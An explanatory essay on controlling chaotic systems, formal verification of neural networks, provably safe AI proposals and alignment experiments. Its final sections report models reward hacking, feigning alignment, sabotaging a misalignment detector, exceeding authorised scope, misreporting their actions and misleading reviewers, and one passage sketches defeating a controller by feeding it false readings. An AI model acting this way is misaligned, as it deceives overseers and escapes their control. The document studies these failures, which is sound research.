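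Even a decidable question can take too long to answer. Blanc and Bournez (2023), in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, found conditions under which the question belongs to *PSPACE*, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. The memory can grow no faster than some polynomial, such as n² or n³, in the input length n. The system must be *polynomially robust*, which means that for questions n bits long, the answers stay the same under disturbances of size 2⁻ᵖ⁽ⁿ⁾, where p is a polynomial. It must also stay within a bounded box and follow a rule that is quick to compute and doesn't stretch distances without limit.

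There can be far too many cells to store, so the search has to save memory. To find out whether a chain of at most 1,024 arrows leads from cell A to cell B, it tries every cell C as a halfway point. For each C, it checks whether chains of at most 512 arrows lead from A to C and from C to B, splitting those checks the same way. After ten halvings, only single arrows are left. The search stores only about ten halfway points at once, but it repeats the same checks an enormous number of times.

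*PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) proves that reachability for robust systems is complete for a version of PSPACE adapted to real numbers, in both continuous and discrete time. *Complete* means that every problem in the class can be translated into this one, so any method that made reachability easy would make the whole class easy. Checking a robust continuous system is therefore much like checking a digital machine with limited memory, in that its behaviour is decidable but the check may be hopelessly slow.

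The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each variable's range is divided into 1,000 parts, a system with three variables has a billion cells, which a computer can handle, but a system with 100 variables has 10³⁰⁰, which is far too many.

### Room for error that keeps shrinking

For some systems, a different definition of robustness leaves reachability undecidable. Henzinger and Raskin (2000), in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, studied systems that switch between modes while other quantities vary continuously, like a heating system whose thermostat turns the boiler on and off. They allowed a quantity to change at any rate within a given range, like a clock that may run slightly fast or slow. Researchers had hoped that undecidability came only from treating the timing of events as infinitely precise. Henzinger and Raskin therefore disregarded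 any single course of events and considered only "tubes", bundles of courses in which the same things happen at very slightly different times.

Reachability is still undecidable for these systems. It is decidable if all the clocks are perfectly accurate, with or without the tubes.

The main reason is that every tube has some width, but there is no minimum width. A machine could, for example, store 0 as any delay between 1/2 and 1 second, 1 as any delay between 1/4 and 1/2, 2 as any delay between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on. Every number then has some room for error, but that room shrinks toward zero as the numbers grow. Asarin and Bouajjani disturb the system at every step, so small errors can add up over a long run, whereas Henzinger and Raskin only require that a run would still count if its events happened at slightly different times.

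Which of these definitions suits a real machine depends on physics. Bournez and Campagnolo report no agreement on what counts as a realistic model of noise. The tubes are a rather generous model, because a real clock's error can't shrink below some minimum, whatever the computation requires. Even so, people who dismiss undecidability because real systems are noisy should specify the kind of noise.

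### Controlling without predicting

All these theorems are about predicting what a system will do if nobody interferes. They don't prove Dyson's claim that analog systems escape control, because a system that is hard to predict, like the rider's horse, may still be easy to steer.

Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman found a test for whether people can steer a system in which every effect is proportional to its cause. The state is a list of n numbers, s, and the controller chooses an input u at each step. The next state is As + Bu, where the matrix A describes what the system does by itself and B describes what the input does. If there is no limit on the size of the inputs, the controller can take the system from any state to any other exactly when the matrix

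[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n, meaning that n of its columns are independent of one another.

For example, a cart on a frictionless track has position p and speed v. At each step, p increases by v, and v increases by the push u. A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and B is the column (0, 1) because the push affects only the speed at first. AB is the column (1, 1). Neither B nor AB is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the cart passes the test. To move the cart from rest at position 0 to rest at position 5, the controller pushes with 5 and then with −5. After the first push the cart is still at 0 with a speed of 5, and after the second it is at 5 with a speed of 0.

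Now suppose two clocks run at exactly the right rate, but one is ten minutes ahead of the other, and a single knob moves both forward by the same amount. If the state is how far each clock is from the correct time, A leaves it unchanged, so B and AB are both the column (1, 1) and the rank is only 1. The knob can't set both clocks right because they stay ten minutes apart, even though their readings can be predicted indefinitely.

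### Holding a chaotic system still

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that small corrections can make a chaotic system settle into regular behaviour. The method works on the logistic map with r = 3.9, where x varies chaotically and an error of a millionth in measuring it makes a forecast worthless within a few dozen steps.

Apart from 0, the only value at which x would stay put is x* = 1 − 1/r, or about 0.744. In practice x never stays there, because the slope of the map at that point is 2 − r = −1.9. If x starts slightly above x*, it will be 1.9 times the original distance below x* after one step, 3.6 times that distance above it after two, and so on.

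Suppose a controller can measure x and make small changes to r. Raising r by a small amount c raises the next x by about x*(1 − x*) × c, or 0.191c. If x is now a distance d above x*, its next distance will be approximately

−1.9d + 0.191c.

This is zero if c = (1.9/0.191)d, so the controller should change r by about ten times the deviation. If it may change r by at most 0.1, it can start as soon as x is within 0.01 of x*.

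For example, if x is 0.01 too high, it would next be about 0.019 too low without a correction. If the controller raises r to just under 4.0 for one step, x is only 0.0009 too low. The controller then sets r 0.009 below its usual value, and x comes within 0.00001 of x*. Small errors remain because the formula treats the map as a straight line near x*.

The controller leaves r alone until x enters this narrow window by chance, which usually takes no more than a few hundred steps. Halving the largest permitted change in r roughly doubles the wait. According to lecture notes from Caltech, only this waiting is specific to chaos, and the corrections come from ordinary control engineering.

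Noise does little harm if it is small enough. In this example, x stays in the window as long as noise moves it by less than about 0.009 at each step. In a similar simulation with two variables, Ott and colleagues added noise that was occasionally large enough to push the system out of the window. The system then moved chaotically until it returned.

The controller never has to predict x more than one step ahead. For the values of r that Rojas and Yampolsky found, no program can compute even the long-run statistics, but someone who can start x near x* and adjust r could still hold x there. The controller doesn't need to know the equation either. Ott and colleagues explain how to estimate the resting point, the slope and the effect of a correction from measurements. Later in 1990, experimenters who had no equations for a physical system used the method to switch it between two regular motions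 at will. In *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems*, Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues extended the method to systems with more variables.

Ott and colleagues consider chaos useful because a chaotic system passes close to many regular motions, and a controller can select any of them with small corrections. In a system that isn't chaotic, small corrections change the behaviour only slightly.

### From chaotic maps to AI systems

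The logistic map shows that a chatbot isn't necessarily uncontrollable just because nobody can predict what a conversation with it will look like after fifty exchanges. Frequent small corrections may work even when long-range forecasts fail. This is most plausible when an AI system operates physical equipment, such as a heating system, where engineers can measure temperatures, know roughly what each valve does and can say which temperatures are acceptable.

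A general-purpose agent seldom meets these conditions. The controller of the logistic map knows from a formula or measurements what a small change in r will do, but developers seldom know what a small change to a large model's weights will do. The state also includes whatever the agent has changed on other people's computers, much of which the developers may be unable to see. The target for the logistic map is the number 0.744, but nobody can specify good advice as a number. The controller can also let x wander harmlessly for a few hundred steps until it comes near the target, whereas an agent could do a lot of damage before its behaviour happened to come close to acceptable.

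The logistic map also doesn't resist control. The limit of 0.009 applies to any disturbance, even a deliberate one, so an opponent who could only move x by less than that could never push it out of the window. A capable agent might have other options, such as interfering with the measurement. If the controller receives a false reading of exactly x* at every step, it never changes r, and a deviation of 0.001 grows to more than 0.01 in four steps.

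## Formal verification of trained networks

The tank and the logistic map follow rules that fit on one line. A trained network's rule is far longer, but anyone who has the weights can write it out, and a single pass through the network always ends. People can therefore ask which outputs a network can produce from a given range of inputs, much as they can ask which levels the tank can reach.

### From a range of inputs to a range of outputs

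Suppose a tiny network controls an electric heater. Someone requests x kilowatts, between 0 and 2, and the network decides how much power y the heater gets. It has two neurons of a common type called *ReLU*, which replaces any negative number with 0:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

y = a − b

A request for 0.6 kilowatts gives a = 0.6 and b = 0, so the heater gets 0.6 kilowatts. A request for 1.8 gives a = 1.8 and b = 0.8, so the heater gets 1 kilowatt, which is the most it ever gets. An engineer who doesn't know this wants to prove that the heater never gets more than 1.5 kilowatts. Testing a hundred requests wouldn't prove it, because the requests in between would remain untested.

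The simplest method computes the range of each value in the network from the ranges of its inputs. If x is between 0 and 2, then a is between 0 and 2, and b is between 0 and 1. The upper bound on y is the largest a minus the smallest b, which is 2, and the lower bound is 0 − 1 = −1. These bounds are correct, but they are three times as wide as the true range of 0 to 1 and don't prove the limit of 1.5. They are too wide because the method combines a = 2, which occurs only when the request is 2 kilowatts, with b = 0, which occurs only when the request is at most 1.

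The engineer can split the range into three pieces and try again. For requests from 0 to 1, b is 0 and y is at most 1. For requests from 1 to 1.5, a is at most 1.5 and b is at least 0, so y is at most 1.5. For requests from 1.5 to 2, a is at most 2 and b is at least 0.5, so y is at most 1.5. Together, these bounds prove the limit. This works well with one input, but splitting the range of each of 100 inputs into three would give 3¹⁰⁰ pieces.

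A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. Since b is never less than x − 1, y is never more than x − (x − 1) = 1. And since b is never more than x/2 in this range, y is never less than x/2, which is at least 0. This gives the exact answer without any splitting. The choice of bounding line matters. For example, b is also never less than 0, but using that bound would only show that y is at most 2. The best current tools search for good lines automatically, and where lines aren't enough, they separately check the cases where a neuron is on and where it is off.

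Loose bounds are a bigger problem in deep networks. If every layer made the range three times too wide, ten layers would make it about 59,000 times too wide. According to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), methods of this kind can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

### A hard problem with many easy cases

Each neuron that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so 300 such neurons give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the verification problem is *NP-complete* for ReLU networks. Roughly, this means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that quickly found one whenever one exists would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

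The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a host wants Ann to come, or Bob to come, or Carl to stay away. Let A, B and C each be 1 if that guest comes and 0 if not. The neuron max(0, C − A − B) then outputs 1 if the wish fails and 0 otherwise. The network has one such neuron for each of the host's wishes and adds their outputs to count the failures. Extra neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The total can be 0 exactly when some guest list satisfies every wish, so a method for deciding whether the total can be 0 would also decide whether such a list exists.

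Katz and colleagues tried their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. One requirement is that a network never indicates that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished.

These checks are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per check. Four tools also solved all 100 of the competition's logic puzzles, which had up to 100 variables each. NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and these instances evidently weren't among them.

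The competition's main track had 3,373 tasks. In each, a tool had a limited time to prove a property of a network or find an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 tasks, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on six of the 24 sets of tasks.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Time per task | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
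|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Ten rules about which advice fits which situation | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Variants of a sentence get the same class | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small pixel changes leave the label alone | up to 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | Small pixel changes leave the label alone | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
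| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Small pixel changes leave the label alone | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small image transformers | about 70,000 | Small pixel changes leave the label alone | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The winner's share drops from 94% to 91% without the tiny sentence classifiers, which account for nearly a third of the tasks. People who propose tasks also pick ones that are neither trivial nor hopeless, so the share is weak evidence about networks in general. Size alone doesn't determine difficulty. The winner proved every property of the network with 138 million parameters, although some of those tasks let only one pixel change. It left 77 tasks unsettled on transformers about 2,000 times smaller.

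Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. But the proposers had removed the pictures for which they found a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would probably also have scored 200. ACT lost points for ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition. Its work on the transformers may have been impressive, but these tasks can't show whether it was.

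Like the proof checkers for Lean and eBPF, these tools can have faults. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and even the winner gave one. Most tools give a verdict without a proof that others could check, and the organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but a real chip rounds every result, and an analog chip adds further errors.

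### Transformers

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify because of a step called *attention*. For each token, the network calculates how much weight to give to the other tokens it can see. The weights are never negative, and they add up to 1. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example in which the first weight is between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. The first weight is always the largest, because it is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2, which leaves at most 0.3 for the second. A method that ignores the sum can't prove this, because the separate ranges allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5. The heater calculation had the same flaw, because it ignored the fact that a and b depend on the same request.

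Zhang and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. They asked whether the model would still pick the same next token if every number representing the prompt changed by up to 0.002. For 45 of 50 prompts, they could certify that its choice would stay ahead of the 19 next most likely tokens. When they included the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, they could certify the choice for only 20 prompts.

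These certificates are a little weaker than proofs. The method approximates the network with a simpler one, estimates the approximation error by sampling, and doubles that estimate for safety. A search for counterexamples found none, but sampling can miss the worst case.

The permitted change is also tiny, at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so each certificate covers only one prompt that a person could type. The other inputs it covers are numerical variations that correspond to no text. Anyone can find the next token for that prompt by running the model. The researchers also examined a range spanning five paraphrases of a sentence, but only for attention in the first layer of a much smaller model.

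Verifying larger models takes much longer. Zhang and colleagues spent about 45 minutes on each prompt to examine only the second layer's attention in a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They could certify 41% of the cases, but their attacks failed in 91%, so many of the uncertified cases are probably stable even though the method can't prove it.

Other work from 2026 is narrower. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) considers only encoders, which can classify text but don't write it. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) derives tighter bounds on attention and tests them on image transformers. Standard verification tools have to fit all their matrices into the memory of one graphics chip. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) spread the work over several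 chips, as developers do when they train large models.

Language models now reach a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition. More memory and better bounds will narrow that gap, perhaps quickly. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) suggests another route, relating transformers to simpler machines whose theory is well understood. Even a proof that tiny changes to a prompt never change a trillion-parameter model's next token would not tell developers whether that token was a good one.

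### What a formula can express

Researchers can verify image classifiers because they can write the property to be checked entirely in terms a computer can process. Let x be a picture that the network labels "frog". The property is that, for every picture x′ in which each pixel differs from the same pixel in x by at most ε, the network scores "frog" higher than any other label.

The statement can be true even when the network's label is wrong. If the network mistakes a frog for a truck, a tool may well prove that it will keep doing so under small changes to the picture. The two small transformers in the competition label only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly.

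People want a network to give the same label to pictures that look alike to them, and the limit on pixel changes is a stand-in for that. Turning a photograph by a few degrees hardly matters to a person but changes many pixels by far more than ε. Engineers could increase ε, but this lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to withstand changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255, which label about 84% of pictures correctly. Similar networks trained to withstand 8 levels label only about 58% correctly.

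The gap is wider for language, as the sentence classifiers in the competition show. One is supposed to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Its makers took a sentence, produced variants with spelling changes, different words and paraphrases, and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box that contains all the lists. A tool can prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box, but another way of asking the question may fall outside it, and some points inside it may mean something else. Nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers.

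This classifier's task is clearly defined, but no comparable formula exists for "does not harm people". The same paragraph about the dose of a medicine can save one reader and kill another, depending on what they do with it, so no list of forbidden outputs is enough. Developers could train a second network to score outputs for harm and then try to prove that the first network's outputs never score high. That would prove only that the scores stay low, even where the second network scores harm incorrectly. Melo and colleagues' filter has the same problem, since its guarantee depends on what the judge accepts.

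### AI that comes with a proof

Some researchers still argue for requiring proofs. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed building powerful AI that provably meets requirements set by people, and called this the only path that guarantees control.

They don't expect anyone to verify a huge network directly. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that learned to add numbers. An automated method analyzed the network and produced Python code that does the same thing. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the training data. People can then use the code and discard the network, much as someone could read the weights 2 and 3 off the fruit-bill network and write the formula.

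This approach is attractive because training finds the method and a proof verifies it. It worked for addition because the network had learned a short procedure and correct addition has an agreed definition. Nobody has yet turned a chatbot's abilities into readable code, and there may be no short code to find. Cryptographic results also limit what anyone can guarantee by inspecting a trained model.

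*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a more general plan with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose that in the world model for the heater, each kilowatt keeps the room 20 degrees warmer than the air outside, which is never above 12 degrees. The specification is that the room must never be warmer than 35 degrees. The network never supplies more than 1 kilowatt, so the room provably never exceeds 32 degrees and the specification is met. If it is 18 degrees outside one day, the room can still reach 38, because the proof is valid but the world model's limit on the outside temperature was wrong.

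Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, thinks formal verification will fail to provide strong guarantees about nearly everything people worry about. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive such guarantees. Dickson finds it puzzling that supporters of formal verification mostly dismiss limits that engineers have known about for decades.

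The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly complains that proposals that depend on a formal model of biology would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". We don't know what much of our RNA does, and a full model would also need quantum chemistry.

In a first reply to Dickson, Omohundro agrees with most of the specific points but draws different conclusions. Omohundro expects attackers to become much more powerful over the next decade and AI to become better at mathematics, so the past record of formal methods may be a poor guide to their future. Omohundro also wants manufacturers of self-driving cars to supply machine-checkable certificates based on formal models at every level from the chips up.

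Both sides are partly right, because world models vary widely in quality. Engineers understand chips and electrical circuits well enough for proofs about them to be very useful. They understand traffic less well, and nobody has a model that predicts what a million people will do after talking to a chatbot. Engineers can therefore give a strong guarantee about a car's braking software, but they can't guarantee that the car will never hurt anyone. Omohundro's certificates would still help at the lower levels, but together they wouldn't guarantee that the whole system is safe.

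A program can be safe without its safety following from the chosen axioms, as Pérez-Acle's program that searches for its own certificate shows. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem doesn't guarantee a proof of safety for every safe system, because it covers only statements that are true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. Designers can avoid programs like Pérez-Acle's, but they still need to find axioms that describe the world correctly.

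### Britain's change of plan

The largest test of these ideas, the *Safeguarded AI* programme, has changed direction since it began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It has £59 million from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original aims were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs.

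ARIA (2025) published an interview in November about its decision to drop the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop AI for this purpose. The director had expected to select no team, because ordinary progress in AI seemed likely to supply many of the necessary abilities soon.

Ammann (2026), the new director, explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million went to tools that AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Its applications start with cybersecurity, and it is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code that runs on millions of Android devices, as well as systems to contain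 AI agents.

This aim is more modest and more realistic than proving that an advanced AI is safe. The programme's researchers still hope to cover physical systems controlled by neural networks, such as power grids, but their first results will mostly concern programs written for a definite purpose, which have always been the easiest to specify.

### Cheap proofs

Proofs about ordinary software used to be rare because they took so much expert labour. The best-known success is seL4, a small operating system kernel. Ammann recalls that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter, but that the effort needed to prove programs correct had grown too fast as the programs got larger.

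AI is now taking over much of the work of writing proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes how developers train models to do this. The Lean checker accepts or rejects each proof a model proposes, and training rewards the proofs that pass, so no person has to grade them. The paper treats producing verified software as a harder problem than mathematics.

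AI can also write the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write a verifier called Vibecheck over two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 tasks, 56 fewer than the winner, with no wrong answers.

As with proof-carrying code, people can accept work from an AI they don't trust if the checker is sound and the specification is right. Most of the remaining risk is that the specification is wrong. Suppose an engineer asks an AI for a heater controller with a proof that the heater never draws more than 1.5 kilowatts. A controller that never turns the heater on meets this specification, and its proof is very short. The engineer then adds that the heater must supply any power requested up to 1 kilowatt, and the AI delivers a controller that meets the new specification but supplies the power six hours late. An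 AI trained to produce proofs that pass a checker has many chances to find such gaps, whether or not anything in it aims to deceive.

Ammann accepts this, writing that as proof search grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore looks for ways to help people write and examine specifications, for example by showing them odd cases that the current wording allows. AI can draft specifications too, but a person still has to decide whether the draft matches what people want. Reviewing a specification is often much less work than reading the program, since a page of requirements may govern 100,000 lines of code.

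Proofs that are easy to produce should help most with the software around an AI. For example, "No data leaves this machine except through this channel" is a claim about a program, which engineers can state precisely and try to prove, whatever the model inside has learned. If the channel carries emails, they can also prove that each one goes to an approved address, but not that its contents are honest.

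## Experiments on whether trained models follow their specifications

Nobody can prove that the emails an AI agent writes are honest, so developers train their models to be honest and then test them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document in ordinary language on how their models should behave. These documents are specifications only in a loose sense, because two careful readers may disagree about whether a reply counts as honest. Training has to adjust the model's weights so that it behaves as the document describes. Researchers can study what training does by training copies of a model that differ in one respect and comparing their behavior.

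### Insecure code and expired medicines

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They *fine-tuned* the model, meaning they trained it a little further, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and did not warn the user about it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, when they asked the model about other things, it advised a bored user to try random expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile or dangerous to people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, and *Nature* later published the work.

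A copy of the model trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers, so extra training on code was not enough to cause the misalignment. Another copy was trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a good reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. It gave almost no misaligned answers. Since the code was the same, the misalignment depended on what the request implied. Hiding a security hole in a customer's program is malicious, unlike showing one to a class, and the model seems to have learned the malice along with the code.

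A fourth copy, trained to comply with harmful requests, agreed to them much more often than the insecure-code copy did but gave far fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Emergent misalignment is therefore more than a loss of the habit of refusing. However, the 20% rate comes from eight hand-picked questions, and another AI model graded the answers. Most of the open models tested showed a weaker effect.

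Some of the same researchers found that narrow training can change unrelated behavior even when the training data isn't malicious. According to Astral Codex Ten, a model trained to use 19th-century bird names began to behave like a 19th-century person, asserting for example that a woman's place is in the home. Someone reviewing the list of bird names would have little reason to check the model's opinions about women. Shared weights may be the cause, as in the fruit network, where correcting the price of one basket changed the bill for another.

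Some people who worry about AI, including Yudkowsky, have speculated that this is good news, because if a few bad examples can make a model broadly bad, a few good ones might make it broadly good, and developers wouldn't have to cover every situation. But if training on a few thousand lines of code can change a model this much, later training may undo the good behavior just as easily.

In later work, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for causes. Before the narrow training, they recorded the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output, for each test question. From these they could predict how well aligned the answers would be after the training. The training also shifted the activations in similar directions for the training prompts and the test questions, which fits the idea that both depend on the same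 parts of the network. They tried different learning schedules, looking for one that taught the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, but found no strong example. The effect is therefore partly predictable, at least for someone who already suspects it and has access to the model's internals.

### Learning to cheat

No developer would deliberately train a product on sabotaged code, but developers do reward models for passing automatic checks, some of which have loopholes. A model is *reward hacking* when it exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task.

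In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on whether this spreads too. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to do things nobody had trained it to do. It considered harmful goals and pretended to be aligned, and when the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

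The researchers then tried the standard fix, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and training favours the ones they prefer. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but was still misaligned when programming. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the fix had worked.

Changing the wording of the training prompts worked better. When the prompts said that cheating was allowed, much less of the other bad behaviour accompanied it. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating made the other behaviour worse. Similarly, in the earlier experiment, requesting the same code for a computer-security class prevented the damage by giving the model a legitimate reason to write it. These results suggest that developers should avoid stating a rule and then rewarding the model for breaking it, because the model may learn to break rules in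 general.

In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. Astral Codex Ten reports that the resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated in dozens of ways, including in a simulation of the conditions that led to the July break-in. On tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, it was no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet. The researchers could get it to do those two things only when the grader was clearly visible and the prompt said that the model would be graded.

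Cheating spread widely in the 2025 experiment but stayed mostly within graded tasks in this one. The experiments used different models and different training, so we can't tell by comparing them what contained it. Both results mean that good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence about behaviour in another, and Hacker Opus, for example, would pass a test made up of ordinary conversations.

### Keeping to written rules

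In these experiments, the models' training conflicted with their rules. Developers train released models to follow the rules, with mixed results.

In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed Ahmed, Percy Liang and colleagues tested 16 models against their developers' published documents. They split the documents into more than 100 statements, generated prompts to test each one, and had AI models judge whether the replies complied. They found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The judges included the developers' own models, on the reasonable view that a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's rules when another of its models is the judge. This is a low standard, because the judge may share the tested model's blind spots.

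Vague wording can explain some of these failures, but models also break clear rules. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises with a defined scope and explicit prohibitions. It counts any step outside the scope or against the rules as cheating, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. An automated monitor reads each model's full reasoning and actions but may miss some cases, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. AISI found cheating by every model it tested, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions. Both models evidently understood the specification, so clearer wording wouldn't have helped much.

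Rates like these can change quickly from one model to the next. After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the released product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, argues that the two models came out less than two months apart and probably had similar training, so OpenAI would have needed to fix serious problems very fast. The similarity in training is a guess, and OpenAI could have fixed the problems that fast. A better reason for caution is that the test imitates an incident OpenAI had strong reason to train against, so a perfect score might not carry over to other opportunities to misbehave.

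OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, ahead of its planned October release, after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to exceed its authorised scope without checking back. The improvement in GPT-6 Astra therefore did not carry over automatically to the next model, but the tests caught the problem and OpenAI was able to withhold the model.

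### AI agents that repair other models

Developers can try to retrain a model that breaks its rules. The most systematic evidence that this works comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They picked ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, reward hacking, privacy violations and *sycophancy*, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, they chose a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters and set five AI agents to work on it.

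Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads earlier research, proposes a training method and trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scores the result. The agents can see one another's methods and scores, and keep trying for up to 48 hours.

The score measures what fraction of the possible improvement a method achieves. If the untrained model gets 60% on a test and the retrained one gets 70%, the method has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. Each failure has three to five tests, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of the fractions. With three tests, that is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 0.4, 0.4 and 0.05 of the three gaps scores 0.2, while an ordinary average would give it 0.28. A method that leaves any test unimproved scores zero, so it is hard to get a high score by improving on only one test.

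Chen and colleagues also took precautions against false improvements. The agents could not use test questions as training data or copy answers from a stronger model. A method was disqualified if it clearly reduced the small model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Each failure also had another test that the agents never saw.

On all ten failures, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on this hidden test. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. An automated auditor that tests a model in invented situations, over up to five exchanges, found less of the bad behaviour in almost every comparison. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise, so the variety of tests seems to matter.

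The failures decreased but did not disappear. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after submitting them, whereas the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. Even so, the result matters considerably for correctability if developers can search for repairs at about $4 an hour.

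They also ran a test closer to real use, in which Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat weaker model, had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the improved version scored 65% on the automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's training. Sonnet 5's best method used only about 2,400 examples. In this test, however, the agents were optimising for the audit, so it could no longer serve as an independent check.

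A monitor found cheating by the repair agents in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent scored an unchanged model again, hoping to get a better result by luck, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its method. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

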